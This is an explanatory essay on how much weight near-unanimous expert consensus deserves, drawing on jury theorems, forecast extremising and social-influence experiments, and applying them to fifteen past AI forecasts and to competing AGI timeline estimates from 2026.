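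In early November 2026, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might soon meet its own definition of progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI. A week later, it declared that it had. Both statements were based on what Anthropic expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to Europa Press, Anthropic also admits in the prospectus that the data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a major acceleration only after it has happened.

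## What theory and experiments say about near-unanimous opinion

Whether near-unanimous agreement among experts is better evidence than a narrow majority depends on how the experts came to agree. People usually trust experts more when nearly all of them agree. For example, they would give much more weight to a prediction that a machine won't reach some milestone within ten years if nine in ten specialists made it than if six in ten did.

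### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting large majorities comes from a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest jury theorem. If a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, then the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 92% in a group of eleven.

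The same arithmetic makes a majority vote less accurate than the individual voters when they are usually wrong. If each of eleven people is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 8% of the time. People with a good general record can still be this bad at one class of question, such as whether a steady trend is about to break.

Under Condorcet's assumptions, a unanimous vote is extremely strong evidence. Suppose ten experts, who judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, all say that a milestone won't be reached. The chance that all ten would say this is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, if they are right, and 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, if they are wrong. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A listener should multiply the odds that the experts are right by this number, so someone who began at even odds would end up 99.98%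 sure.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that the original theorem assumes voters are equally competent, better than chance and independent, and that each picks one of exactly two answers. Independence is the least realistic assumption for experts, who read the same papers and often had the same teachers. An example in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) shows how much the theorem depends on it. For each question, a number t is drawn uniformly between, say, 10% and 100%, and every voter then has a probability t of being right. Each voter is right 55% of the time overall, which satisfies Condorcet's condition on competence. But t falls below 50% on 44% of questions, and on those a large electorate will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. The majority of a million voters would therefore be right only 56% of the time, compared with 55% for a single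 voter.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argue in a handbook chapter of the same title that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified premises. They still defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

How much more reliable depends on the correlation between the members' errors. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters that n correlated ones are worth:

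n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between any two voters, 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. At a correlation of 0.2, ten experts are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. At 0.1, a thousand experts are equivalent to about ten, and adding more can't raise the total above ten. The formula measures how much the split of the vote varies by chance. It doesn't directly give the probability that everyone is wrong, but a simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) does. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 they are all wrong about once in 2,000, and with 0.5 about once in 66.

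### A five per cent chance of a common-cause error

Suppose the ten experts in the example also have a 5% chance, c, of making a common-cause error, in which they all rely on the same false assumption and say "no" whatever the truth. Otherwise, each expert's accuracy, p, is 70%.

If the true answer is "no", the experts can agree on it in two ways. Either the common-cause error has occurred, with probability c, or it hasn't and all ten have separately found the right answer, with probability (1 − c)p¹⁰. If the true answer is "yes", they can all say "no" because of the common-cause error, again with probability c, or because all ten have separately gone wrong, with probability (1 − c)(1 − p)¹⁰. The likelihood ratio is now

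[c + (1 − c)p¹⁰] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − p)¹⁰]

The numerator comes to 0.077 and the denominator to 0.050, so the ratio is about 1.5 instead of 4,800. A listener who began at even odds should end up only 61% sure. One expert alone would have given a ratio of 2.1, so hearing nine more agree has weakened the evidence. Ten people who are each right 70% of the time seldom all agree independently, so their unanimity is a sign of a common cause. For the same listener, the probability of a common-cause error has risen from 5% to 79%.

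Experts may all agree simply because the question is easy, so unanimity isn't always suspicious. If each expert were right 99% of the time, the ratio would be 18. It can never exceed 1/c, which is 20 here, because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least c. Physicists all reject perpetual motion machines, and their unanimity is no reason to trust them less, because centuries of failed attempts have made c tiny.

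Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the same effect for police line-ups. From an experiment in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, they estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent one 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only one person fits the description, and that each witness in a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95% certain, and each witness after the third lowers the probability of guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

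Gunn and colleagues connect this result with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom all of them condemned. The Talmud's reason, which isn't statistical, is that a sentence had to wait a day in the hope of new points for the defence. But on the paper's figures for line-ups, the probability of guilt would be scarcely better than chance if 23 witnesses were unanimous. Gunn and colleagues warn that their curves for the Sanhedrin are unlikely to be exact, partly because the judges talked to each other.

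Dissent can therefore make the majority's view more credible. The table uses the paper's 90% figure for the ten experts. A common-cause error still has a 5% chance of occurring, but it now makes each expert say "no" nine times in ten instead of always.

| Experts who say "no" | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Likelihood ratio, 5% chance of a common-cause error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 4,800 | 2.5 |
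| 9 of 10 | 880 | 7 |
| 8 of 10 | 160 | 21 |
| 7 of 10 | 30 | 22 |
| 6 of 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If a single cause could mislead all ten experts, agreement among seven or eight of them is much stronger evidence than agreement among all ten. This result depends on invented probabilities, and nobody has measured c, the probability of such a shared error, for AI researchers. On easy questions, where each expert might be right 99% of the time, unanimity would again be stronger evidence than a nine-to-one vote.

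### Extremising

Researchers who combine probability forecasts often give what sounds like the opposite advice, which is to treat the group as too timid. They extremise the average forecast, moving it further from 50%. If the average is p, the usual formula replaces it with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. With a = 1, nothing changes, and a value below 1 moves the forecast towards 50%.

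Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why average forecasts tend to be too cautious. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. If the best available forecast is 90%, a forecaster can overshoot by at most ten points but undershoot by as many as ninety, so random errors pull the mean down but don't affect the median in this way.

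The other cause affects the median too. Sensible forecasters know that they lack some of the evidence, so they keep their forecasts closer to 50%. Suppose three people start at even odds, and each has a different piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. Someone who had all three pieces could multiply the odds, getting 27 to 8, or 77%. The average of the three forecasts is still 60%, and extremising it with a = 3 gives the same 77%. If all three had read the same newspaper article instead, there would be only one piece of evidence, and the right value of a would be 1.

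Baron and colleagues tested the formula on a tournament in which nearly 2,000 people forecast international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each of 80 yes-or-no questions, they divided the forecasters by self-rated expertise. They then looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters | Average used | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
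|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremising improved the scores by 9% to 29%. The less expert forecasters needed more of it, as the theory predicts for people who each know less of the evidence, and afterwards they scored better than the experts. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the amount of extremising using the same questions they used for scoring.

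Other tests also favoured extremising. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) combined forecasts from over 2,000 people in several ways and found that extremising helped more than giving extra weight to skilled forecasters or recent forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), a related method beat several standard ones on 69 geopolitical events. These two papers share most of their authors with Baron and colleagues' study, so they are not fully independent confirmations. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) corrected individual forecasts before averaging their log-odds, and improved on the simple average's Brier score by 26.7%.

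### The cost when forecasters share an error

Extremising relies on the forecasters having different evidence. If they have the same evidence, it adds unjustified confidence. With a = 2, a 10% forecast becomes 1.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score improves from 0.01 to almost zero. If it does happen, the score worsens from 0.81 to 0.98, and the log score falls from −2.3 to −4.4. Extremising this forecast improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen less than about 5.6% of the time.

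If ten people all say 10%, they may have ten separate reasons or one, and the forecasts alone can't show which. Ungar and colleagues concede that if everybody gives the same forecast, it may be best not to extremise at all. In later research, Baron and colleagues found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were already too extreme. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that an analyst is free to choose a, and for a new subject there may be no past results to guide the choice.

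Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used four years of tournament data to study why combining forecasts improves accuracy in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2022). Simple averaging helped almost entirely by cancelling random errors. A more complex method, which usually extremises, also combined the forecasters' separate information and reduced their bias. But when nearly all the forecasters belonged to one team and had shared what they knew, the complex method did worse than averaging on a suitable scale.

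Satopää and colleagues also found that forecasters were unlikely to have different information long before an event, because most of the relevant news had yet to appear. Extremising helped that early mainly because the individual forecasts were too close to 50%. But the earliest forecasts they studied were made only about two months before an event. Their results give little support for extremising forecasts about AI in 2040, where forecasters have the same few trends to extrapolate and may already be overconfident.

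The usual formula also moves a forecast towards whichever of 0% or 100% is nearer, which can be the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that, strictly, an analyst should move the forecast away from the prior probability, which is what people would have forecast before seeing their own evidence. Suppose a type of event happens 2% of the time, and a group forecasts 10% for one case because its members have found reasons to think it more likely than usual. If there are two separate, equally strong sets of reasons and each member has seen only one, the combined forecast should be 38%. The formula with a = 2 and no prior would give 1.2%.

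### What happens when people see each other's answers

Experts rarely form their opinions alone. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how other people's answers affected the estimates of 144 students in Zurich, who were split into groups of twelve. The students estimated six facts, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between rounds, they saw nothing about the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's answers for the remaining two. They earned money for coming close to the truth but not for agreeing with each other.

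Lorenz and colleagues averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale, because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary mean. For the murders, the true number was 198, the ordinary mean of the first answers was 838, and the logarithmic average was 174. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's average hardly became more accurate. The estimates also tended to shift so that the true number lay nearer the edge of their range than before, yet the students became more confident.

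People have some reason to move their estimates toward each other's. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120, for an average of 90. If each sees the other's guess and both move to 90, their average stays the same, but their mean squared error falls from 1,000 to 100. Each person's estimate has improved by using information the group already had. An outsider would be wrong to treat their agreement as two independent estimates of 90.

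The experiment used factual questions and gave students numbers but no arguments. Ungar and colleagues found the opposite effect in their tournament. Forecasters who could see what others predicted did better than those who worked alone, and those who worked in teams of 15 to 20 and explained their reasoning did better still. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to explain such conflicting results. They found that the effect depends on both how much a few people dominate the exchange and how the group's first estimates are distributed. Discussion can therefore improve a forecast, but afterwards the members' agreement is no longer a good measure of its reliability.

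### The "surprisingly popular" answer

A majority can also be wrong when some members of the group know the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates this with the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people surveyed agreed, probably because they knew Philadelphia as a large, historic city in Pennsylvania. A minority disagreed, presumably because they knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because both sides were about equally sure.

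Their solution is to also ask people what percentage of the others will say yes. People who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree with them. People who knew better expected to be in the minority, so they also predicted many yes votes. The actual share of yes votes was lower than the average prediction, which made the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly popular one.

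Prelec and colleagues tried this on 490 items. Students judged statements about state capitals, online workers answered trivia questions, dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions from photographs, and art professionals and students guessed the prices of artworks. The surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority's overall, with a reduction of 48% for state capitals and 14% for trivia. But Prelec and colleagues had chosen many of the questions because they could mislead a majority. Every statement about a capital named the state's largest city, for example. The gain on ordinary questions may well be smaller.

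The results for art are the most relevant to rare events. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. Forecasters who all start from the knowledge that scientific breakthroughs are rare can likewise form a large majority against one, even if many of them have seen signs that it is coming.

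The method works only if some of the group have the relevant evidence and people can predict their colleagues' answers reasonably well. In the trivia study, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, which left little chance of overturning a majority. The method would also have confirmed the majority view among the language researchers of 2022, who overestimated support for scaling by thirty points. For a forecast, it can at best identify the answer that the group's present evidence favours, and there is no informed minority to find if nobody has yet seen the evidence that will matter.

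Prelec and colleagues also simulated many questions of this kind. Majorities of 55% were right only slightly more often than chance, while majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time. Large majorities therefore deserve more trust than narrow ones on average, at least in a model where people's evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed, which leaves out errors that have a common cause.

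### When to trust an extreme aggregate

The limit of 1/c on the likelihood ratio can be used to judge a very confident forecast. If an event would seem 50% likely without the experts' opinion, a forecast of 1% requires a likelihood ratio of 99, so the chance of a common-cause error must be about 1% or less. If such events usually happen 10% of the time, a ratio of 11 is enough, and the chance of a common-cause error can be as high as 9%. An extreme forecast about a rare kind of event may therefore be reasonable even if the experts add little information beyond the usual frequency, but it will fail if that frequency comes from a period that has ended.

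An extreme aggregate forecast deserves more trust when the forecasters recorded their opinions before seeing anyone else's, and when they reached the same conclusion from different evidence and methods. A chip designer, an economist and a mathematician who agree for unrelated reasons are less likely to share a mistake than three members of one laboratory. The forecast also deserves more trust if the event is near and the group has learned the results of many similar forecasts, because its record then shows how often it is wrong when nearly certain. If the forecasters differ in what they know, the true probability may be even more extreme than their average.

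A near-unanimous forecast deserves less trust when all the forecasters give the same reason, particularly if that reason is a base rate or the failure of today's methods. Agreement is also weak evidence when it follows discussion, or when dissenters have left the field or keep quiet. The same is true of a figure near 0% or 100% that an analyst produced by extremising, which means pushing the combined forecast further from 50%, unless the analyst can show that the forecasters had separate information. Near-unanimity calls for the most caution when the question is whether a process is about to change, because everyone's experience comes from before the change.

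## Did extreme consensus on AI carry signal?

Nobody has measured how often a shared mistake misleads a whole group of AI researchers, but past cases allow a rough check on how far to trust them when they nearly all agree. The table below lists fifteen cases where either roughly nine in ten members of a group agreed or the group's pooled probability was at most about 10% or at least 90%.

### Fifteen extreme forecasts

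| Claim | Made in | Group | Strength of consensus | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No immediate prospect of useful machine translation | 1966 | ALPAC | All seven members signed | No such system by 1976 | None |
| Hand-designed features are the way to recognise images | 2010–2012 | ImageNet contestants | One deep network in three contests | AlexNet won in 2012 | Beaten by ten percentage points |
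| Computers need at least ten more years to win at Go | 2012 | Turing Award winners | One person chose less | AlphaGo won in 2016 | At least six years too late |
| Convolutional networks are the way to recognise images | 2014 | ImageNet contestants | Almost all teams | Error rate fell by two-thirds by 2017 | None |
| No HLMI by 2025 | 2016 | AI researchers | 10% chance of HLMI | None by 2025 | None |
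| Four hard tasks not feasible by early 2022 | 2016 | AI researchers | Under 10% chance for each | None achieved by February 2023 | None |
| AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker by early 2022 | 2016 | AI researchers | 90% | Achieved in 2019 | None |
| AI won't match the best Putnam entrants by 2026 | 2016 | AI researchers | Under 10% chance that it would | Achieved in 2025 | 50% date about 26 years too late |
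| Nine tasks feasible by 2026 | 2016 | AI researchers | At least 90% for each | Four achieved by early 2023, the rest unclear | Probably overconfident |
| Best scores on four AI tests will fall within stated ranges | 2021 | Hypermind crowd | 90% for each | Two did | 38 points too low on MATH, 10 on MMLU |
| No Olympiad gold for AI by 2025 | 2022 | XPT participants | Chance of gold: experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Gold in July 2025 | Brier scores 0.835 and 0.955 |
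| Many other unlikely events won't happen | 2022 | XPT participants | Low probabilities | They didn't | None |
| AI won't help solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | 2025 | LEAP experts | 10% chance that it would | Two solved in 2026, prize decisions pending | Brier score 0.81 if "yes" |
| No further Millennium problem solved in 2026 | Autumn 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 10% chance of one | Riemann hypothesis, November | Brier score 0.81 |
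| AI won't be speeding up AI progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Under 4% chance that it would | METR's estimates imply about 1.7 times | Brier score above 0.92 |

Six of these forecasts came true, seven failed and two were mixed. These totals mean little because they depend on how the forecasts are grouped into rows. One row covers all the unlikely XPT events that didn't happen, and if each event had its own row, the successes would far outnumber the failures.

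The last row is the newest and the least certain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this acceleration had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their August model. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Counting that share multiplicatively gives an AI speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's part would be only about 1.2, and the August forecast would not have failed.

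The table leaves out the 83% of language researchers who rejected scaling in 2022 and the 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted it in 2025, because neither majority was near-unanimous. It also leaves out individuals such as Simon and Minsky. It omits the superforecasters' low probabilities for the MATH and MMLU scores because they partly reflect the narrow range of scores that counted as the result.

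### Extreme against mild forecasts

If extreme consensus is more reliable than mild consensus, the same people's forecasts near 0% or 100% should turn out right more often than their forecasts nearer 50%. The best test is the 2016 survey of AI researchers, because Levermore (2023) judged all 32 of its narrow tasks, whatever their forecast probability. The expected numbers below use his rough estimates of the probabilities within each band.

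| Probability of being feasible by early 2022 | Tasks | Expected to be achieved | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

All five extreme forecasts were right, while 17 of the other 27 (63%) were on the right side of 50%. This is only weak evidence that the extreme forecasts were more reliable, because five forecasts drawn at random from the 32 would all be right about 13% of the time. The four tasks with the lowest forecasts were also easy to rule out for the next few years: translating a language nobody had seen before, proving theorems fit for top journals, winning the Putnam competition and writing a bestseller.

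The advantage disappears at the ten-year mark, in 2026. The researchers had given nine tasks at least a 90% chance of being achieved by then, and another nineteen between 50% and 89%. AI has clearly achieved four of the nine (44%) and eight of the nineteen (42%). Both figures are minimums, since most of the verdicts date from early 2023, but so far the predictions researchers were nearly sure about have come true about as often as those they thought merely likely. The only task they still put below 10% at ten years was the Putnam competition. Their doubt about it was correct in 2022, but AI had mastered it by 2025.

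The unlikely XPT events are better evidence for extreme forecasts, but the forecasters needed little knowledge to get them right. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat a rule that assumed no change. Extreme consensus is reliable on questions like these, but so is putting a low probability on everything unusual.

### Betting against the consensus

The 2016 list doesn't support the view, which some people hold, that near-unanimity is a reason to expect the opposite. For that view to be right, an event would have to become more likely when experts dismissed it. AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks (31%) by February 2023, but none of the four that researchers had given less than a 10% chance. The unlikely XPT events that didn't happen are also evidence against the view.

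A weaker claim is that extreme forecasts are overconfident, so events given a 5% chance happen more than 5% of the time. This looks right in mathematics. Forecasters gave the Putnam result, the Olympiad medal and both Millennium outcomes a chance of about 10% or less, and AI achieved all four, although one Millennium question is still awaiting resolution.

Someone who bet against confident forecasts like these could have profited while losing nearly every bet. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance, so a bet on it at fair odds would have returned about 43 times the stake, and someone making such bets would break even by winning one in 43. At the experts' 8.6%, they would need to win about one in twelve. The medal therefore doesn't show that confident experts are usually wrong, since betting against them can be profitable even when they are usually right.

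One of the XPT's most lopsided forecasts is still open. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the superforecasters will have missed by even more than they did on the Olympiad. But the result will depend on his judgement of what counts as AGI, so forecasters who underrated AI could still score well if his standards are strict.

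### Do large revisions lead to more of the same?

A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. If next month's news is equally likely to leave a probability at 10% or raise it to 30%, today's forecast should be 20%. If people used evidence perfectly, past revisions would not predict the direction of the next one. If large revisions tended to be followed by more in the same direction, that would show that forecasters react too little to news, and if they tended to be reversed, that would show that forecasters react too much.

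This reasoning applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but median dates behave differently. If a breakthrough is equally likely in any year and the median wait is ten years, each year without one moves the median date one year later. A sensible forecaster may therefore suddenly move the date much earlier, then move it slightly later several times.

The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts fit the idea that revisions continue. Its main milestone used to be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*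 and wrote that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later they made by far their largest revision, again toward earlier dates.

The sequence looks less regular if it starts earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, with median estimates somewhat later. The group had promised to revise its dates in either direction, and repeated that promise when it shortened its timelines in the spring of 2026.

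Over a longer period, forecasts of general AI have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues find this in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. On Metaculus, forecasts for some versions of AGI, including ones that require robotics, went from fifty years away to five. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement between methods strengthens the signal, but warn that every method has serious limitations. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters have all watched the same few companies release the same models.

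Other revisions went in the wrong direction, too far, or not far enough. Robert Hyatt moved his date for computer chess from 2000 to 2010–2020, but Deep Blue won in 1997. On FrontierMath, the AI Digest participants who answered before OpenAI announced o3 forecast too low, and those who answered afterwards forecast too high. Ajeya Cotra may have raised her forecast of AI's time horizon too far in early 2026. The XPT's superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts after hearing about Minerva, but not by enough.

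Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees both mistakes in the revisions of November 2026. He thinks many people were catching up with evidence they should have used months before, and worries that some of them then overcorrected. The cases give no rule for telling which mistake a particular revision contains.

### Selection by surprise

Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would look inaccurate in a history of turning points. If they gave a hundred independent events a 5% chance each, about five would happen. Historians would write about those five and ignore the other 95, and a table drawn from their histories would show only five confident forecasts, all of them wrong. The Go and ImageNet rows of the table come from this kind of history.

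Lists of failed predictions are even more selective. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open", so it has no category for predictions that came true. One falsified entry is I. J. Good's 1965 claim that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Good could have meant a probability of 51%, in which case the failure is almost no evidence about his judgement. The archive also includes the *Life* magazine quotation that Minsky denied.

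AI Forecast Ledger does record successes, but only one of its settled predictions, the Olympiad gold medal, came true. The outspoken people it lists were mostly too optimistic, while the XPT's forecasters were much too pessimistic about the one event that happened. Neither website can show how often a confident consensus fails, because both collect statements by individuals.

Another problem is that claims that something will never happen can be refuted but never confirmed. Bar-Hillel's view that machines would never equal an average translator is one example. Adding more such claims to the table could only add failures. By contrast, a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can only be confirmed.

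The fifteen rows also amount to far fewer than fifteen independent tests. Five come from the 2016 survey, and six wholly or partly concern mathematics. The misses on the Putnam competition, the Olympiad and the two Millennium questions share a cause, so they may count as little more than one miss. Multiplying the probabilities of these four events gives less than one chance in 10,000 that all would happen, but that assumes they are independent.

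Analysts need a count of all the extreme forecasts, including the dull ones that came true. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. An analyst would need about fifty independent forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence whether events given a 5% chance happen 15% of the time, but the 2016 survey supplied only five extreme ones at its first scoring.

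### Forecasts for general AI in 2026

Today's best-known forecasts of general AI are more than twenty years apart.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
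| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Under LEAP's definition of AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a commercially available system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. The forecast of a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 assumes that this happens. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the 50% date to about 2057.

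The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about AI in the XPT, but here they are slightly more optimistic. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. The superforecasters had been furthest behind, and they seem to have revised their views the most. On a ten-level scale that compares technologies, their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose about twice as much as the experts' rating did between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

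Sentinel is a small group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the group moved its forecast from 2031 to about 2028. In the spring, Sentinel had told a reader that its forecasters' median predictions were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The middle value, 2031, matches the group's earlier forecast, and the furthest date, 2050, matches the LEAP experts' median.

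The timing of the forecasts explains only a little of the gap. LEAP's panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem or METR reported on Anthropic. But Kokotajlo's August forecast also came before those events, and it gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The definitions explain more, because an AI that runs a laboratory's research could exist years before an AI can do the work of every lawyer, accountant and manager and a panel agrees that it can.

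In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) bases his main objection on this difference. METR's report was about automating AI research, so it gives no reason to reconsider the view that progress in other occupations will stall for lack of data. He also suspects that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from having more computing power for experiments. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but later grew less comfortable with them.

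The AI Futures Project supports its forecast with several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods draw heavily on evidence about one company, so they are not independent. One of them takes the August model and keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. Even in the model's most aggressive version, fewer than one in 25 did. This filtering is sound if the model was right and the world took an unlikely path, but if the model was wrong, the remaining futures may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed and reached no strong conclusion.

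LEAP's answers also imply an extreme forecast. If the probability of AGI, given that it arrives this century, rises in a straight line from zero in the spring of 2026 to 25% in 2039, it will be about 3% by the end of 2027. Allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century reduces that to about 2%. The real curve may not be straight, but the probability by the end of 2027 must be small.

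Past cases give good reason to distrust a figure that low. Similar groups gave similar probabilities for AI's results in mathematics, mainly because such things had rarely happened before, and that reasoning failed once the process changed. As in mathematics, programs can check many of the results in AI research, and the companies are working hard on it. A reader can reasonably expect a superhuman AI researcher much sooner than LEAP's date for AGI suggests.

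The cases give much less support for moving LEAP's date for AGI to 2027. Benchmark scores and proofs often came earlier than predicted, but large effects on the economy mostly came later, and LEAP's definition of AGI covers all office work. The AI Futures Project's record also points to somewhat later dates than its forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which is close for such a bold scenario.

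Mowshowitz takes a middle position, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. For AI that can do all office work by the end of 2027, LEAP's forecast implies a 2% chance, and the middle of the AI Futures Project's range is 50%. A reader who gave LEAP's figure four times as much weight would arrive at about 12%. Changing LEAP's figure to 1% or 3% would move that result by less than a percentage point, but weighting the two forecasts equally would raise it to 26%, and the fifteen cases don't establish which weights to use.
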